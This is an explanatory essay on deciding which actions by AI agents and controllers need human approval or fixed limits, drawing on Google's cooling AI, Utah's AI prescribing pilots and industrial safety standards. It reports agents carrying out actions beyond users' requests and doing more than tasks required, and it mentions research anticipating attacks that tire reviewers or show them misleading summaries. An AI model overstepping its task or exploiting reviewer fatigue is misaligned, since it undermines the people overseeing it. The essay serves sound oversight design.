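The hardest decisions are urgent and have severe consequences, but no one can write a precise rule for them. An example is how a car should respond to an object it cannot classify. An engineer can use a cruder rule and accept that it will block more safe actions, or limit where or how fast the machine operates so that there is more time to respond.

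### Putting a price on an error

A rough calculation can show which actions need a check. Suppose an agent gets an action wrong with probability p, and someone notices in time with probability d. Recovery then costs k, while an unnoticed error costs L. The expected loss per action is

p[dk + (1 − d)L].

With p = 1%, d = 90%, k = $50 and L = $100,000, the loss is 0.01 × (45 + 10,000), or about $100. Errors that someone notices account for only 45 cents of it. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

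| Change | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| Recovery costs nothing | $100 |
| Errors are ten times rarer | $10 |
| People notice 99% of errors instead of 90% | $10 |
| An unnoticed error costs $500 instead of $100,000 | $1 |

Here, noticing more errors helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. In practice, the share of errors noticed (d) may be far below 90%, because agents often fail without any error message, as in the airline-booking tests.

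Suppose one action in 500 is wrong and an unnoticed error costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $100 per action. If a reviewer spends two minutes approving each action, at a cost of $2, and catches half the errors, the total falls to about $52, so the approval is worthwhile. A fixed check that catches 95% of errors lowers the total to about $5.40, even if it also blocks 2% of good actions at a cost of $20 each. If an unnoticed error costs only $500, the expected loss is $1 per action, which is less than the $2 cost of the approval.

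These figures are invented, and real values of p and d are hard to know. An average is also a poor guide when L includes deaths or the end of a company, because no number of successful actions makes up for one such loss.

### The value of keeping options open

Another disadvantage of an irreversible action is that nobody can use what they learn afterwards to change the decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing natural land. They showed that even someone who cares only about average outcomes should sometimes hold off on an irreversible development that looks worthwhile on average.

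Suppose an agent could erase an old archive and save $1,000 in future storage costs. The company has a 10% chance of needing the archive, in which case losing it would cost $8,000. Erasing it now is worth 1,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = $200 on average, which seems better than keeping it forever.

Now suppose the company will know in a month whether it needs the archive, and a month's storage costs $50. By waiting and erasing the archive only if nobody needs it, the company gains an average of 0.9 × $950 = $855. The extra $655 comes entirely from using the new information. If the company would learn nothing in that month, waiting would waste $50.

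The argument supports delaying an irreversible action when useful information is coming and the action will still be possible later, but it does not justify delaying the action forever.

### Where official guidance draws the line

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as power stations and waterworks. In their guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information.

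The agencies give examples of AI uses for each level of a plant, from the machinery up to the offices.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
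| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work |

Most of these uses inform people instead of controlling equipment. The exception is level 1, where the agencies list small predictive models close to the machinery. They place language models mainly at levels 4 and 5.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention if AI does update the control logic. The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with preset thresholds for when to do so. That fallback works only if the old system is maintained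 and people can still run it, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI may erode manual skills.

Industrial safety standards take a similar approach. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries. Engineers who follow these standards normally separate the system that runs a plant from the one that shuts it down in an emergency. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the control system should not disable it.

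A learned controller has to be reasonably good even with a separate safety system, because that system can fail. At level 2 of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508, a rarely used safety function must fail less than 1% of the times the plant needs it. Suppose a boiler's shutdown fails 1% of the time. If a learned controller drives the boiler to its temperature limit once a year, the boiler overheats about once a century. If the controller reaches the limit every week, the boiler overheats about once every two years.

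The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest safety integrity level. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is more permissive. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI outside the safety function, which may or may not be able to affect it. It also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can adequately assess them with existing safety standards, with other methods they can identify, or with neither. A simple learned model that passes such an assessment could therefore be used in a safety function. Where no adequate methods exist, one option is to have a conventional component enforce limits on the AI. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

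### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly under operators' supervision.

Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the settings before applying them, according to Cooling Post. ITOps Times reports that the AI system had eight safety mechanisms. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time.

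A learned controller suits the choice of settings because nobody can write down the best ones for every combination of weather and server load, and a poor choice usually wastes only a little energy before the controller chooses again. The limits that protect the servers are much easier to state, so the local controls can enforce them.

However, fixed limits on a controller's actions cannot guarantee the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of learned cooling control in two commercial buildings, which reduced energy use by 9% and 13%. The designers could guarantee limits on the controller's actions, such as a minimum water temperature, but could only predict whether later sensor readings, such as room temperature, would stay within limits.

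Limits also reduce energy savings. Gamble and Gao acknowledge they deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Its savings still rose from 12% to about 30% over its first months as it collected more data.

The savings given up may now be fairly small. Google reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, which means cooling and other overheads used 0.09 units of energy for every unit used by the computers. Even if cooling accounted for all of that overhead, cutting it by another 30% would save only about 2.5% of a data centre's energy. This is a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size, but probably not enough to justify a greater risk of overheating.

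It is unclear how much of Google's present efficiency comes from AI. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 report of cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, and that published savings are often not comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says critics faulted the 40% figure because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. In better-documented work, Google cut cooling costs by 17.9% with model predictive control, which, like a predictive safety filter, uses a model of the plant to plan ahead.

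### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a medical use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026, a one-year pilot began under this rule in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults.

The AI can choose only from a short list of low-risk creams and gels. Fixed "hard stops" block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. These checks are only as reliable as their inputs, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant. The severity limit is a number on a clinical scale, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. If the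 AI grades severity from the photographs, the fixed limit depends on a learned judgement.

Physician checks become less strict in three stages. The news report differs on some details from the state's description, which covers pilots of this type in general.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's AI office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
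| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review them weekly, once they agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and it has missed no hard stops |
| 3 | Physicians check a sample every week | Physicians check at least 10% every month |

After a serious adverse event, the AI returns to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. Every prescription is also issued under a physician's licence.

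Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the AI needs only similar results in Utah to meet the 95% threshold. A test of 100 cases would be weak, because an AI that physicians would agree with only 92% of the time has an 18% chance of reaching 95%. With 500 cases, that chance falls below 1%. The state requires results from "hundreds of cases", which makes the test much more informative.

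It is also unresolved whether the pilot's AI needs federal review that a state cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it might, because it may count as a medical device.

### When approval becomes a habit

Actions too risky to automate are usually sent to a person for approval, but people who approve many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do.

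Letting users write their own rules does not solve this. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent should ask about. Their agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. These participants blocked fewer such actions than a group that approved actions case by case without writing rules.

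*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an approval gate can exhaust the reviewer it depends on. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, of which five have an expected loss of $100 each and the rest $1 each. A reviewer who checks only the five risky actions and catches 90% of the errors prevents $450 of losses, and the reviewer's time costs $10. If the reviewer has to check all 300 and catches only 20% of the errors, the review prevents $159 of losses and costs $600.

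Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists remedies that do not rely on a tired reviewer's judgement: breaks, rotation between tasks, later audits, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. Fixed rules can also reduce the number of approval requests, since a program can check the 300th amount or payee the same way as the first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on software practitioners' accounts, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

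### When waiting does the harm

When a gate blocks an action, the opportunity to act may be lost. For example, a patient may run out of medicine, or the deadline for contesting a charge may pass. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports acting in these cases, because waiting is the irreversible choice.

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that AI prescribing matters most for people who would otherwise get no care. The service is cheap, starting at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. But the benefit depends on how many users would have gone without treatment, and the pilot has only just begun.

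It can be hard to tell which choice is safer, as in an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic processes renewals of existing prescriptions. If a renewal comes late, a patient may miss doses. But the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every renewal is also a chance for a clinician to adjust the dose or notice a side effect, and that without that review patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, citing monthly reports and the state's power to cancel it. Utah also limits how many AI renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, which reduces the harm the board described without delaying each renewal.

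The decision whether to wait should account for the cost of waiting as well as the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong renewal has an expected loss of $100, while waiting for a doctor carries a 2% chance of a lapse in treatment that costs $10,000. Waiting then costs $200 on average and is the worse choice.

What a gate should do if nobody answers a request depends on what happens when the action is blocked. Blocking is a good default for a payment but a bad one for cooling, because servers overheat if the cooling stops. Google's fallback was therefore conventional control instead of a shutdown.

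### Reversible steps that add up

An agent can cause an irreversible result through steps that would each be reversible on their own. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a file. Deleting either copy is reversible while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the file. A gate that labels "delete a copy" as reversible allows both deletions.

Steps that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. An agent might make a folder public and later move a confidential report into it. It can undo both steps, but that won't undo the leak if a stranger has already downloaded the report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, so even a careful reviewer may approve the last step.

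Small recovery costs also add up. If each step costs $5 to undo and the gate allows any step that costs less than $50 to undo, an agent can take 400 steps that would together cost $2,000 to reverse. People may also build on the early steps, which makes those steps harder to undo.

A gate can address much of this by checking whether the agent could still return to its last checkpoint, and at what total cost, rather than checking only the latest step. In the file example, this check blocks the second deletion. With a total budget of $200, it also stops the 400-step agent after 40 steps so that someone can review the work and set a new checkpoint. Someone still has to think of combinations such as the public folder and write rules for them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. A budget for the whole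 task would at least limit this.

### What would justify moving the line?

Every restriction has drawbacks, and the case for keeping it weakens as models improve. If a model makes fewer harmful errors than the rule or person checking it, the check may do more harm than good. A fixed boundary would also preserve the errors of fixed rules, including some that a better model could avoid.

But if people become less watchful as a model improves, the expected loss falls by a smaller proportion than the error rate. In the first example, suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. If people still notice 90% of errors, the expected loss falls from $100 to $10. If they notice only half, it falls to $50. An organisation that loosens a restriction should therefore measure how many errors people notice as well as how many the model makes, for example by planting known errors.

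A record without errors is weaker evidence than it seems. The table shows the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a run of independent cases with no errors.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The cases also have to resemble the decisions that the model will take over. Utah first required 250 prescriptions in total before Doctronic's AI could send renewals directly. It now requires 250 for each group of medications, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. Similarly, a good record with one version of the model may not predict how a new version will perform.

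Agreement with experts is useful evidence, but it does not show that a decision was right, particularly if the experts see the AI's answer first and are used to approving it. A better test would be to have experts decide a random sample of cases independently and to track what happened to the patients. Users' approvals of agents' actions are even weaker evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust, so software that learns permissions from these approvals could learn the wrong ones.

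About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician still had to authorise every prescription at that point, so this result applies to the AI and the clinician together. Independent testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and there was no robust evidence yet of benefits. These findings support continuing the pilot but not removing the clinician.

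Utah's office says that its pilots move out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". Restrictions should also return automatically when the evidence changes, as they do in the Nolla pilot after a serious event. Restoring them is easier if the organisation keeps the old procedure and trained staff available.

When a decision is rare and an error would be catastrophic, as with an emergency shutdown, no realistic number of trials could show that a model is reliable enough. But an organisation can reduce the harm a wrong decision would cause, for example by adding a second, independent valve or delaying deletions for 48 hours. Much weaker evidence of the model's reliability may then be enough, because an error would no longer be a disaster.
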